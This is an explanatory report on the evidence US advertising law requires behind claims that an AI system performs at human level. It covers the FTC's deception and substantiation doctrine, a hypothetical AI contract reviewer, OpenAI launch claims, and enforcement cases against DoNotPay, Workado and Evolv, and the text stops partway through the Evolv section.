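# What evidence should back public claims that an AI system performs at human level

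## The legal duty to have proof before making a claim

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often compare their products with people, telling the public that a system reads scans as accurately as a radiologist or drives more safely than a human driver. A claim of human-level performance is a public statement that an AI system does a piece of work as well as some group of people. The evidence for such a claim is usually test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI.

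In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim before using it to sell something. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. The duty dates from a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy, and it applies to software as well as products like aspirin. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the Trump administration has repeatedly reminded companies that existing law applies to AI systems.

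If a subscription service for small businesses advertises that its AI "reviews contracts as well as a lawyer", the legality of the advertisement depends partly on whether the claim is true and partly on what evidence the seller had when the advertisement first ran.

### Section 5 and the test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising in most US industries under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (quoted in FTC, 2016). The original Act of 1914 covered only unfair methods of competition, and the courts read it as a law to protect rival businesses. In 1931 the Supreme Court found no violation by the seller of a thyroid-based "anti-fat remedy" that was unsafe without medical supervision, because the FTC had shown no harm to a competitor. Congress added unfair or deceptive acts in 1938 to give consumers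 the same protection, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal.

The statute does not define "deceptive". The FTC (1983) filled the gap with a policy statement, written as a letter to a congressional committee, which drew a test of three parts from decided cases:

1. The seller must have made a statement, left something out or followed a practice in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
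2. The FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller aims at a particular group, the standpoint is that of a reasonable member of the group.
3. The statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but it has lasted. A federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992, according to an outline from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025).

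The first part concerns likelihood, so the FTC need not prove that anyone was actually fooled or, as the ANA outline adds, actually injured. The second part protects sellers from liability for far-fetched readings. In an older decision that the FTC quoted, the commissioners observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a baker does not deceive anyone by using the name. But if reasonable consumers take more than one meaning from an advertisement and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

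The meaning of a claim also depends on its audience. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement directed at doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, "reviews contracts as well as a lawyer" could mean different things to a bank's legal department and a café owner. Materiality is the easiest part to satisfy here. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as is information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose and efficacy. A seller that puts the comparison with lawyers in its headline would have difficulty arguing that customers did not care about it.

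### Pfizer and the reasonable basis

Under the deception test alone, a regulator would have to prove that a claim is false. If nobody had measured the contract reviewer against lawyers, the regulator would first have to run that study. The FTC removed this burden in *Pfizer* (1972) by requiring advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it.

The drug company Pfizer advertised Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment, on television, claiming that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". FTC staff charged that the company had no well-controlled scientific studies to support these claims. Pfizer had tested the product's safety on animals and people, but *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* reports that the company ran no trial of pain relief in people before the campaign began. Pfizer relied in part on injections of the active ingredient into guinea pigs, which reveal little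 about a cream on human skin, and on records showing that doctors had long used the ingredients.

The commissioners held that a seller needs a reasonable basis before making a positive claim about a product, "whether or not the claim" is true, but they declined to demand controlled trials in every case. They reasoned that without prior proof, the risk falls on the buyer, who pays for the product and takes the loss if it fails, although the seller was the one who could have found out whether it worked. Honest competitors also lose customers to a rival who makes claims without proof. Cas Hobbs, a lawyer who helped to draft the opinion, later recalled that it rested on the "unfairness" half of Section 5 and made a lasting shift in the burden of proof in false advertising cases.

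The FTC's (1984) policy statement on advertising substantiation, attached to a decision against the Thompson Medical company, gave a second justification for penalising unsupported claims even when they are true. According to the statement, an objective claim about a product also implies, usually without saying so, that the advertiser has good grounds for it. A seller who guesses correctly therefore still misleads people about the grounds. The FTC reasoned that this implied message is material because consumers would rely less on a claim if they knew that the seller had no reasonable basis for it.

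Critics disputed the rule from the start. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* argued that Congress had expected an advertisement's legality to depend on whether it was true. It quoted Senator Wheeler, who helped write the 1938 amendment and told colleagues that the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. The historical point has some force, but the FTC reaffirmed the rule in 1984, and a federal appeals court upheld the Thompson Medical decision two years later. The argument about risk is also stronger for AI than it was for sunburn cream, because someone with a sunburn knows within the hour whether the pain has gone, while a café owner who receives a clean report on a lease has no way to know that the software missed a clause.

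### Which statements need proof

The duty covers objective claims, which are those that can be shown to be true or false. The FTC's description of how it applies its policies to food advertising starts with identifying what an advertisement claims, before considering the evidence.

A claim can be express, meaning the advertiser states it and the words establish its meaning, or implied, meaning reasonable people infer it from the advertisement. The FTC identifies implied claims by looking at the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear together, and sometimes asks for outside evidence such as a consumer survey. In the example, the express claim is that the AI's reviews are as good as a lawyer's. One possible implied claim is that the buyer can safely sign without consulting a lawyer.

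Sellers need proof for both the express and the implied claims in their advertisements. The FTC conceded that a firm is unlikely to have evidence for a claim it does not think it is making, but it expects firms to know how their advertisements can reasonably be interpreted. Implied claims may matter more as the agency turns to AI. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. That warning makes sense only if buyers expect something of the outputs that the seller may never have stated.

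Puffery, meaning vague or inflated praise that nobody would take as a factual statement, needs no proof. Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, a guide by a US law firm, divides it into statements too subjective to measure and statements too exaggerated for anyone to believe. Puffery can be hard to distinguish from a factual claim. In a 1963 case, a company advertised an inflatable swimming aid, worn inside a bathing suit, as "invisible" and said that it made the wearer "unsinkable". The FTC accepted "invisible" as far-fetched hyperbole but held "unsinkable" to be deceptive. In a later case, it refused to treat a seller's description of a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" as puffery, because the surrounding claims encouraged buyers to take the phrase seriously.

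Although "The smartest contract tool you'll ever love" is probably puffery, "Reviews contracts as well as a lawyer" is not, because anyone can test it by giving the same contracts to the software and to lawyers and comparing the results. Calling the second claim an opinion offers little protection. The FTC treats an opinion as open to challenge if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it, or if the audience reasonably takes it as a statement of fact.

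### How much proof the seller needs

The amount of proof required depends first on whether the advertisement refers to proof. A claim that a particular kind of proof exists is an establishment claim; the FTC's examples include "tests prove" and "studies show". An advertiser who makes one must have at least the proof it has advertised. The same holds if the advertisement only implies that proof exists. The contract reviewer's advertisement might do this by showing a bar chart with one bar for the AI and one for "lawyers", because most people would assume that somebody had tested both.

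A claim that cites proof can require much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc., et al* (1983) barred the maker of Bayer aspirin from advertising that a pain reliever "has been proven to be superior" unless it had two well-controlled clinical tests. To claim only that the product was therapeutically superior, the company needed a reasonable basis. So a seller who adds "independent tests show" to the line about lawyers faces a higher standard and needs independent tests that show exactly what the line claims. How many studies the law should require is still disputed.

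If an advertisement doesn't mention proof, and nothing else indicates what consumers expect, the FTC assumes they expect the claim to have a reasonable basis. Kelley Drye says this standard usually requires "competent and reliable evidence", a phrase that also appears in FTC orders. It means tests, studies or similar evidence that draw on the experience of professionals in the area. Qualified people must conduct and objectively evaluate them, using procedures that the profession generally accepts as accurate.

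What counts as reasonable depends on the claim. In 1984 the FTC listed six factors for deciding this. Lawyers call them the Pfizer factors, although the 1972 Pfizer opinion worded the list differently and included how far consumers were likely to rely on the claim. The six factors apply to the contract reviewer as follows.

| Factor | "Reviews contracts as well as a lawyer" | Effect on the proof required |
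|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific comparison with a licensed profession, which a buyer without legal training cannot check | Up |
| Product | Software that stands in for professional advice; it poses no physical danger, unlike a drug | Up, but less than for a drug |
| Consequences of a false claim | A missed clause can cost far more than the subscription and may surface only in a dispute years later | Strongly up |
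| Benefits of a truthful claim | A firm that would otherwise sign unread learns of affordable help, which an excessive demand for proof would keep from it | Down |
| Cost of developing the proof | The seller can pay lawyers to review the same contracts, with no patients to recruit or follow | Little reduction for a basic comparison |
| What experts in the field consider reasonable | Lawyers and AI evaluators would probably expect a comparison with practising lawyers on realistic contracts | Up |

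Sellers are likely to object to the cost of testing. Suppose the company pays three lawyers to review each of 100 contracts, at an hour and a half per review and $300 an hour. The bill is 100 × 3 × 1.5 × $300, or $135,000, which is an ordinary expense for a business that advertises nationally. The cost factor has more force for errors that are rare and severe, since finding them may take thousands of contracts.

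The FTC gave no formula for combining the factors. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* objected that an advertiser could conscientiously weigh its evidence under the 1972 list, and the agency could follow the same procedure and reach the opposite result. That criticism is fair for borderline cases. In *Pfizer*, the commissioners accepted that a review of the medical or trade literature, or the informed judgment of experts, could be enough for some products, while only scientific or medical tests would be enough for some hazardous ones. The seller of the contract reviewer might therefore offer the opinion of one experienced lawyer who had tried the software and liked it. That would be a weak basis, because the claim is comparative, the possible losses are large, and a direct test is affordable. Kelley Drye advises companies that compare their products with a competitor's to rely on head-to-head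 testing, and the same reasoning applies when the competitor is a profession.

*Pfizer* also shows why the choice of comparison matters. The company later offered tests comparing Un-Burn with a neutral substance, but the commissioners were not persuaded, because the commercials had promised a particular level of relief and the tests did not measure whether Un-Burn provided it. Likewise, a test showing that an AI contract reviewer beats last year's software does not compare the reviewer with a lawyer.

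### False claims and unsubstantiated claims

The FTC can challenge a claim as false, as unsubstantiated, or as both. To prove that a claim is false, it has to show that the product does not perform as the seller said, whereas a charge that the claim is unsubstantiated depends on whether the seller had adequate evidence when it made the claim. In its action against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", the FTC alleged that the company had never tested its output against a human lawyer's.

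In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms in a case of alleged falsity. Under the orders, the three paid a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Settlements like this usually take the form of a consent order, in which a company accepts binding terms, generally without admitting the allegations. The payment may be a smaller burden than the oversight that follows. Rijo (2026), in *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*, reported that the oversight lasts two decades and that each later breach carries a civil penalty.

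The agency has eased enforcement in other areas. Under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts. But that order penalised Rytr for what customers might do with its tool, not for what the company had said about the tool's performance, so cancelling it did not change the duty to have proof.

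An investigation into substantiation normally begins in private, with a letter asking the company for its evidence or, if necessary, a formal demand. The company must have had that evidence when it made the claim. Suppose the seller of the contract reviewer launches its advertisement in March without a test, then commissions a good study in June that shows its AI does match lawyers. The seller still broke the law in March. The FTC considers later evidence only when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, judging whether apparent defects in the earlier evidence mattered, and setting the scope of an order. The June study might well persuade the agency to drop the matter.

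A seller may also have a respectable study and still make a false claim, perhaps because the contracts in the study were easier than those its customers upload. Good evidence rebuts a charge that the seller lacked substantiation, but the false claim can still be deceptive because the three-part deception test does not require intent to mislead.

### Who else can act

Sellers can face legal action from others besides the FTC. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have their own laws against unfair or deceptive practices, as Kelley Drye notes, and state attorneys general enforce them. Competitors can sue in federal court under the Lanham Act, the trademark statute that also covers false advertising, but they generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just poorly supported. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act when a company misleads investors, for instance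 by overstating in a share offering what its AI can do. The advertising industry also has its own review body, the National Advertising Division (NAD), whose recommendations are not legally binding. The FTC can still prosecute an advertiser after NAD approves its claim, and it does not have to bring a case when NAD finds against one.

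## Working out what a claim of human-level performance tells people

A seller cannot judge whether its evidence is good enough until it knows what its claim means. Before anyone can test a slogan such as "Reviews contracts as well as a lawyer," someone has to turn it into statements that a result could contradict.

Suppose the service costs $40 a month. A customer uploads a lease, a supplier agreement or a set of sales terms, and a few minutes later receives a list of risky clauses with suggested changes. No lawyer sees the result. The company has run one test, on 50 confidentiality agreements into which it had inserted problems, and the software found as many of the problems as three newly qualified lawyers did. The slogan leaves six questions open:

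1. Which lawyers? The test used beginners. A café owner who pays for advice on a lease probably expects someone who has handled many leases.
2. Which contracts? Confidentiality agreements are short and fairly standard. A commercial lease can run to 60 pages, with scanned attachments and handwritten changes.
3. Which parts of the job? The test measured whether the reviewer spotted bad clauses. A lawyer also asks what the client wants, notices what is missing, checks local law and advises whether to sign.
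4. With or without human checking? Software whose mistakes a lawyer corrects is a different product from software alone.
5. Equal on average, or also in the worst cases? Suppose the lawyers and the software each find 900 of 1,000 problems. If the lawyers' misses are trivial, while the software's include five clauses making the owner personally liable for the company's debts, the averages match and the risks do not. A rare but severe error that an average score hides is a tail failure.
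6. Which product version? The company may have tested its most expensive setting in March, while customers on the basic plan in September use a smaller model. The users, inputs, settings and version with which people really use a system are its deployment conditions.

If each of the six questions had only two possible answers, the slogan would have 64 meanings. The seller needs evidence for each meaning that reasonable customers take from it. Its test supports only the claim that, in March, the premium version found as many inserted problems in short confidentiality agreements as three new lawyers did. The café owner is more likely to take the slogan to mean that the version on sale will find what a competent lawyer would find in the café's lease, and will not miss the clause that could close the business.

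The owner is relying on a prediction. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argued that people evaluate systems mainly to predict how they will perform outside the test, and distinguished performance on a set of tasks from the underlying capability that produces it. He imagined a chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Its record against champions would be accurate, but anyone who inferred from it that the program was good at chess in general would be wrong. A reader of the slogan could make the same mistake, because "reviews contracts" describes a general ability and the company has measured only one narrow kind of performance.

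### Five kinds of claim

Companies claim human-level performance in several ways, and the proof they need grows with what the buyer is likely to infer.

| Claim | What a buyer is likely to infer | Proof it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a professional exam | The AI reached the pass mark | The score, the paper and the conditions |
| Matches experts on a benchmark | On tasks like these, experts do no better | A direct comparison with the stated experts on those tasks |
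| Has "PhD-level" knowledge | Its answers are as reliable as a specialist's in any subject | Comparisons with specialists across the subjects claimed |
| Does a whole job | It can handle everything the job involves, including vague instructions and follow-up | Trials of the complete job under deployment conditions |
| Can replace a professional | The customer can safely stop paying the person | Whole-job trials without expert checking, plus a measurement of rare severe errors |

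A claim about exam performance is the easiest kind to support if the seller limits it to the exam. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the model scored 100% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. That score is evidence of how well the model does on the competition. Whether exam results are also evidence of professional skill is a separate question.

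In the same launch post, OpenAI claimed that GPT‑5.2 was its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". It based this on GDPval, its benchmark of work products such as spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations. Expert judges compared the model's work with a professional's and rated it better or equal in 70.9% of comparisons. According to an appendix, the model clearly won 49.8%, so 21.1% were ties and the professional won the other 29.1%. These figures support "at or above" as a description of most comparisons. OpenAI also wrote that the model "outperforms industry professionals", which is true in the sense that it won more often than it lost. The percentages don't show how serious the model's faults were in the comparisons it lost.

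OpenAI answered some of the six questions itself. It called the tasks "well-specified", suggested pairing the model with human oversight, and noted that the product's output might differ slightly from that in the research setting. The answers also depend on the test. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reported that GPT‑5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases" on an internal benchmark of over 40 occupations. Four months later, the company listed GPT‑5's rate of wins and ties on GDPval as 38.8%. The tasks or the judging may have differed, but the two claims would have sounded the same to a buyer.

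"PhD-level" claims tend to have less evidence behind them. OpenAI wrote that using GPT‑5 should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", in a passage about the model's conversational style that cited no comparison with people who hold doctorates. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a briefing that using the model was like talking to "an expert in any topic". The closest evidence in the launch post was GPT‑5 pro's score of 88.4% on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers only physics, chemistry and biology, so the score is weak evidence of expertise in any topic a user might raise.

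OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a sales post from September 2026, made a claim about whole jobs, describing the model as "built for all the work businesses need to get done". A busy reader will probably take "built for" to mean that the model can do all that work, though a careful one might take it to mean only that this is the model's purpose. OpenAI supported the claim with customers' praise and with scores that compared Astra with other AI models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials didn't include GDPval, OpenAI's own test comparing AI models with professionals.

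Large companies are more cautious about claiming that their products can replace people. In the GPT‑5 post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional". The contract reviewer's slogan has no such caveat. It is worded like a benchmark claim, but it is aimed at people who would otherwise hire a lawyer, so many of them will take it to mean that the product can replace one.

### How regulators find the implied claims

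The FTC calls an advertisement's overall message its net impression. Ohlhausen (2013), in *Opinion of the Commission*, explained when the commissioners need outside evidence of that message. The case was against POM Wonderful, which had advertised pomegranate juice with references to heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The commissioners need no survey if an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement's words, pictures and arrangement. They look for outside evidence if the claim is barely discernible. They must also consider any such evidence that either side introduces. An advertisement is treated as making a claim if at least a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers would take that message from it.

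The method relies heavily on judgment. An administrative judge found disease claims in 19 of the 43 items that FTC staff had challenged. On appeal, the commissioners reviewed 39 of them and found such claims in 36.

Many of POM's advertisements linked free radicals to disease, said the juice's antioxidants neutralised free radicals, and left the reader to conclude that the juice worked against the disease. POM objected that the FTC was supplying missing steps. The commissioners replied that POM had made the connection through its explanatory text and its references to studies. A page for the contract reviewer could do the same by placing "One missed clause can sink a business" above "Our AI reads every clause" and a picture of someone signing. The FTC could find a claim that it is safe to sign, even though nothing on the page states it.

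An exact number can also imply scientific proof. POM had advertised that eight ounces of juice a day "can reduce plaque by up to 30%", meaning plaque in the arteries. Most of the commissioners reasoned that nobody could know such a percentage without scientific measurement. Ohlhausen, who wrote the opinion, disagreed with them about the two advertisements concerned. By the majority's reasoning, "94% as accurate as a lawyer" is an establishment claim even if the seller never mentions a study.

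When the meaning is uncertain, a seller can run a survey. It might show its page to 200 small-business owners, and show another 200 the same page without "as well as a lawyer". If 35% of the first group and 10% of the second believed they could sign without legal advice, the phrase would account for about 25 percentage points. The FTC's 1983 policy statement did not set a percentage for a significant minority, but a seller would struggle to argue that a quarter of its audience is too few to count as one.

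Demonstrations also make implied claims, because viewers tend to assume they are seeing normal performance. Mon, in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, described a December 2023 video in which Google's Gemini model appeared to respond in real time to speech and live video. Google had used still images and text prompts, and had shortened the outputs and the delays. The industry's review body, NAD, doubted that the on-screen words "sequences shortened throughout" corrected the impression. A demonstration can also suggest a broader skill than it shows. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's videos showed the model formatting a legal contract. Formatting a contract requires no judgment about its terms, but a viewer could easily conclude that the model can do legal work.

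Fine print rarely corrects a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. Litton Industries surveyed only service agencies that it had authorised, and disclosed this in small type. The FTC found the disclosure inadequate because the headline had misdescribed who took part. The contract seller would have a similar problem if it wrote "lawyers" in its headline and "newly qualified" in a footnote. In the same case, though, the FTC accepted small type for a qualification of only limited relevance. POM's hedging also failed, because the commissioners held that calling studies "promising" or "encouraging" put a positive spin on them without limiting the claim.

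AI companies often put the answers to the six questions in notes. In its opening line about GPT‑5, OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone’s hands". Further down, it disclosed that it had run its evaluations at a high-effort setting, the upper bound of what a user might experience, and that a smaller model takes over once a user reaches the usage limit. Those notes are candid, but they qualify the promise to "everyone", and someone who reads only the first line will miss them.

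### "Human-level" and "superhuman" as puffery

A seller might defend such phrases as puffery, which the FTC described in *Pfizer* as the kind of advertising theme for which neither it nor consumers would expect documentation. A practical test for "human-level" is therefore whether a buyer would expect the company to have checked the claim.

A conference banner reading "Human-level AI for a better tomorrow" probably doesn't tell people that anyone has compared the system with humans, since it names neither a task nor a group of people. "Human-level contract review" names a task, and most buyers would assume that somebody had made the comparison. "Superhuman" is harder to interpret because it is often a joke or a boast in ordinary speech, but AI researchers use it literally for systems that beat the best people at something, as chess programs do. "Superhuman patience with your inbox" needs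 no evidence, but "superhuman contract review" implies that the software beats lawyers. That claim needs stronger evidence than "human-level contract review" does, because a test showing a tie would contradict it.

An advertisement with an obviously exaggerated headline can still make a factual claim. POM ran an advertisement headed "Cheat Death", with a noose around the neck of a juice bottle. Nobody would take the headline literally, but the text below it mentioned preventing heart disease, and the commissioners found that the advertisement as a whole made a factual health claim. Similarly, OpenAI's description of Astra as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model" resembles a boast on its own ("aligned" means acting as people intend). But the same post reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than a named competitor's model in one internal test, which encourages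 readers to take at least "aligned" as a measured result.

Experts are least able to present a claim as a personal view, because the FTC generally treats expert opinion as a representation of fact on which consumers are entitled to rely. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. AGI loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but it has no agreed definition, so there is little to test and Brockman's statement is closer to puffery than "PhD-level" is. People do treat "PhD-level" as a claim they can check. In IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, IBM employee PJ Hagerty responded "It does not" to Altman's comparison.

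### Which statements count as advertising

Product pages clearly count as advertising, and launch posts almost certainly do too, even when they read like research summaries. OpenAI's post for GPT‑5.2 gives benchmark results and methods, but also prices and the subscription plans that include the model. In the POM case, FTC staff challenged newsletters, web pages and press releases along with conventional advertisements.

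The law on executives' interviews is less settled. The FTC's staff also challenged four media appearances by POM's owners and managers, including one in which Lynda Resnick told Newsweek that the juice was "40 percent as effective as Viagra", as recorded in The Tan Sheet's *POM Wonderful Says Interviews Fall Outside FTC Advertising Scope*. The administrative judge ruled that the interviews were not advertisements. According to *Administrative Judge in FTC Versus POM Wonderful Lowers the Bar*, a legal commentary, he relied heavily on the fact that POM had not paid for them, a test that fits poorly with promotion on social media. The commissioners did not adopt his ruling and left the interviews out of their findings on liability. Tushnet (2013), a law professor, pointed out that the FTC's authority covers deceptive commercial speech even when it is not an advertisement.

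An interview given to promote a launch could therefore be open to challenge. Altman called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model ever" on television just after its release (Fox Business, *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*), and OpenAI's sales post made a similar claim. But a journalist's questions make an interview more than a sales pitch, and regulators have reason to be wary of policing news programmes. The case for treating the interview as advertising becomes much stronger if the company puts the clip on its product page.

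Research papers have the best claim to protection. The leading decision is *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.*, written by Lynch (2013) for a federal appeals court. ONY and Chiesi sold competing lung treatments for premature babies. Chiesi paid for a database and a study, and doctors who had worked for it as consultants published an article associating ONY's product with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death. ONY sued for false advertising, arguing that the article left out data on length of hospital stay, which would have shown that the babies given Chiesi's product were healthier to begin with.

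The court dismissed the case. Lynch wrote that scientific conclusions are tentative and other scientists can test them, so "the trial of ideas plays out in the pages of peer-reviewed journals". His reasoning applied only if the data were not fraudulent, the authors described their data and methods accurately, and the subject was one of genuine scientific disagreement. The authors had also disclosed who paid them. Chiesi and its distributor had promoted the article to sell the product, which the court also allowed because ONY did not allege that they had misstated the article's conclusions.

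The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive raised the obvious objection by asking whether a company may build its own dataset, publish a paper on it and then use the paper to win customers. AI companies are well placed to do this, since many design the benchmark, run the test and sell the product. The court's reasoning also fits them less well, because outsiders can't repeat a test on an internal benchmark and many AI papers appear online without peer review.

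The audience for a claim matters too. Tushnet (2013), in *Disputed scientific conclusions not actionable under Lanham Act*, thought it unclear whether the decision would apply to claims made to people other than specialists. Specialists seem to discount benchmark scores. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy and product work. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score was not enough to decide the question, and those in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions. The sample was small, but a café owner is unlikely to be as sceptical as people whose job includes choosing models.

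*ONY* also concerned a competitor's lawsuit under the Lanham Act and New York law, so it does not settle what the FTC may do under Section 5. POM, too, argued that it had only described study results accurately. The commissioners rejected that defence because POM's advertisements, read as a whole, conveyed more to consumers than the studies had found.

Model reports, the technical documents that companies publish with a new system, fall between papers and advertisements. A report written for researchers resembles a paper, but when a launch post refers buyers to it for the details behind a claim, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5's factual accuracy, the report becomes part of the seller's case for the product. If the contract company published its test in full, stating that it used 50 confidentiality agreements and three new lawyers, it would have a good argument that the paper is scientific speech.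 If it then put "Study finds our AI matches lawyers" on its home page, that statement would be advertising, and it would omit the details that made the paper accurate.

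## Government cases over AI performance claims

US authorities have accused several companies of overstating what their AI could do. The case closest to the contract reviewer's involved DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself a "robot lawyer" and settled with the FTC in January 2025. The other cases concern software that detects AI-written text, finds weapons, recognises faces, summarises hospital records or makes phone calls. All the cases ended in settlements, so the authorities' accounts of what went wrong are allegations.

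### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could write "ironclad" demand letters, draft contracts and leases, and prepare lawsuits for small claims court. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot's work "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own writing.

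The FTC took these advertisements to mean that the service operated like a human lawyer. Under the FTC's reading, the software would apply the relevant law to a customer's situation, use legal knowledge to avoid complications such as a missed deadline for suing, and find legal violations on a customer's business website and explain how to fix them.

DoNotPay built the service from language-processing software, a chatbot and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the legal features worked like a human lawyer, and that its employees hadn't checked the quality and accuracy of most of the features' output. It had neither employed nor retained lawyers to check it. None of the technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law.

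The complaint's account of one feature suggests that a lawyer who tried it for just ten minutes would have seen that it did not gather the facts a lawyer needs. An assault victim who selected "Sue Now" could describe the incident only in a short phrase. If the victim typed a question, the chatbot gave an irrelevant reply about updating personal details. The software then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

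The FTC charged that DoNotPay's comparison with a lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that DoNotPay falsely advertised that its tool could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

The State Bar of California opened an investigation into DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the company's chief executive promised the bar that it would stop using the "robot lawyer" description. FTC staff still found the description in two app stores in November 2023.

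### What the DoNotPay order requires

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay paid $193,000, roughly what 900 general members would have paid in a year. The order, which lasts 20 years, also required the company to email everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The main restriction covers far more than law. DoNotPay may not claim, without adequate evidence, that a product performs a "professional service" like a professional in the field. The order defines professional services as work that people have traditionally done and that requires either of two things:

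- advanced knowledge of a field, usually acquired through long specialised study
- invention, imagination, originality or talent in a recognised artistic field.

The definition's examples include accounting, architecture, translation, teaching, photography, scientific research and medicine. The order would apply if DoNotPay advertised a new translation app as equal to a human translator. The definition would probably not cover an AI that drives a taxi, because driving requires neither long academic study nor artistic talent.

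The order also requires DoNotPay to have evidence before it makes a claim, as any advertiser must, and to rely on that evidence. The evidence must be sufficient in quality and quantity by the standards generally accepted in the relevant fields, and it must show that the claim is true "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence".

That last condition prevents a company from advertising its best result and ignoring the rest. Suppose the seller of the contract reviewer runs five sound tests, and the software matches lawyers in only one. Under an order like DoNotPay's, the seller could not use that one test to support its slogan.

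The order sets no minimum number of lawyers, documents or tests, leaving those to the standards of "the relevant fields", which for a robot lawyer presumably means law and AI evaluation. Neither field has an agreed test for whether software works as well as a lawyer, so a company in DoNotPay's position would have to design one and be ready to defend it.

For five years after it last makes a covered claim, DoNotPay must also keep the material it relied on and any test, study, analysis or customer complaint in its possession that contradicts or qualifies the claim. It would have to keep, for example, an employee's written finding that the software misreads leases. The company need not publish these records, but it must give them to the FTC within ten days of a written demand.

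Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked for clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, saying that its restrictions on unsupported claims were enough to address the alleged deception. Under this order, DoNotPay can still sell legal software that nobody has compared with a lawyer, as long as it does not advertise that the software performs like one.

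### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. The FTC (2025) reported in its notice of the proposed settlement that the company claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Workado also said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

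The FTC alleged that the range of training material was much narrower, consisting only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). When it announced the case, the FTC reported that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. A customer who checked 1,000 blog posts would expect about 20 mistakes based on the advertised accuracy but would get about 470.

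The tool may have worked well on academic abstracts. If Workado had measured 98% accuracy on abstracts and advertised that figure only for abstracts, the FTC would have had a much weaker case. Similarly, the contract reviewer's test on confidentiality agreements supports claims only about its performance on those agreements.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy or effectiveness of its detector unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado did not have to pay anything, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

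### Evolv and IntelliVision

Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other venues. It advertised that they detected weapons, ignored harmless belongings, and were more accurate than ordinary metal detectors. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while setting off alarms for items such as laptops and binders. In October 2022, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student.

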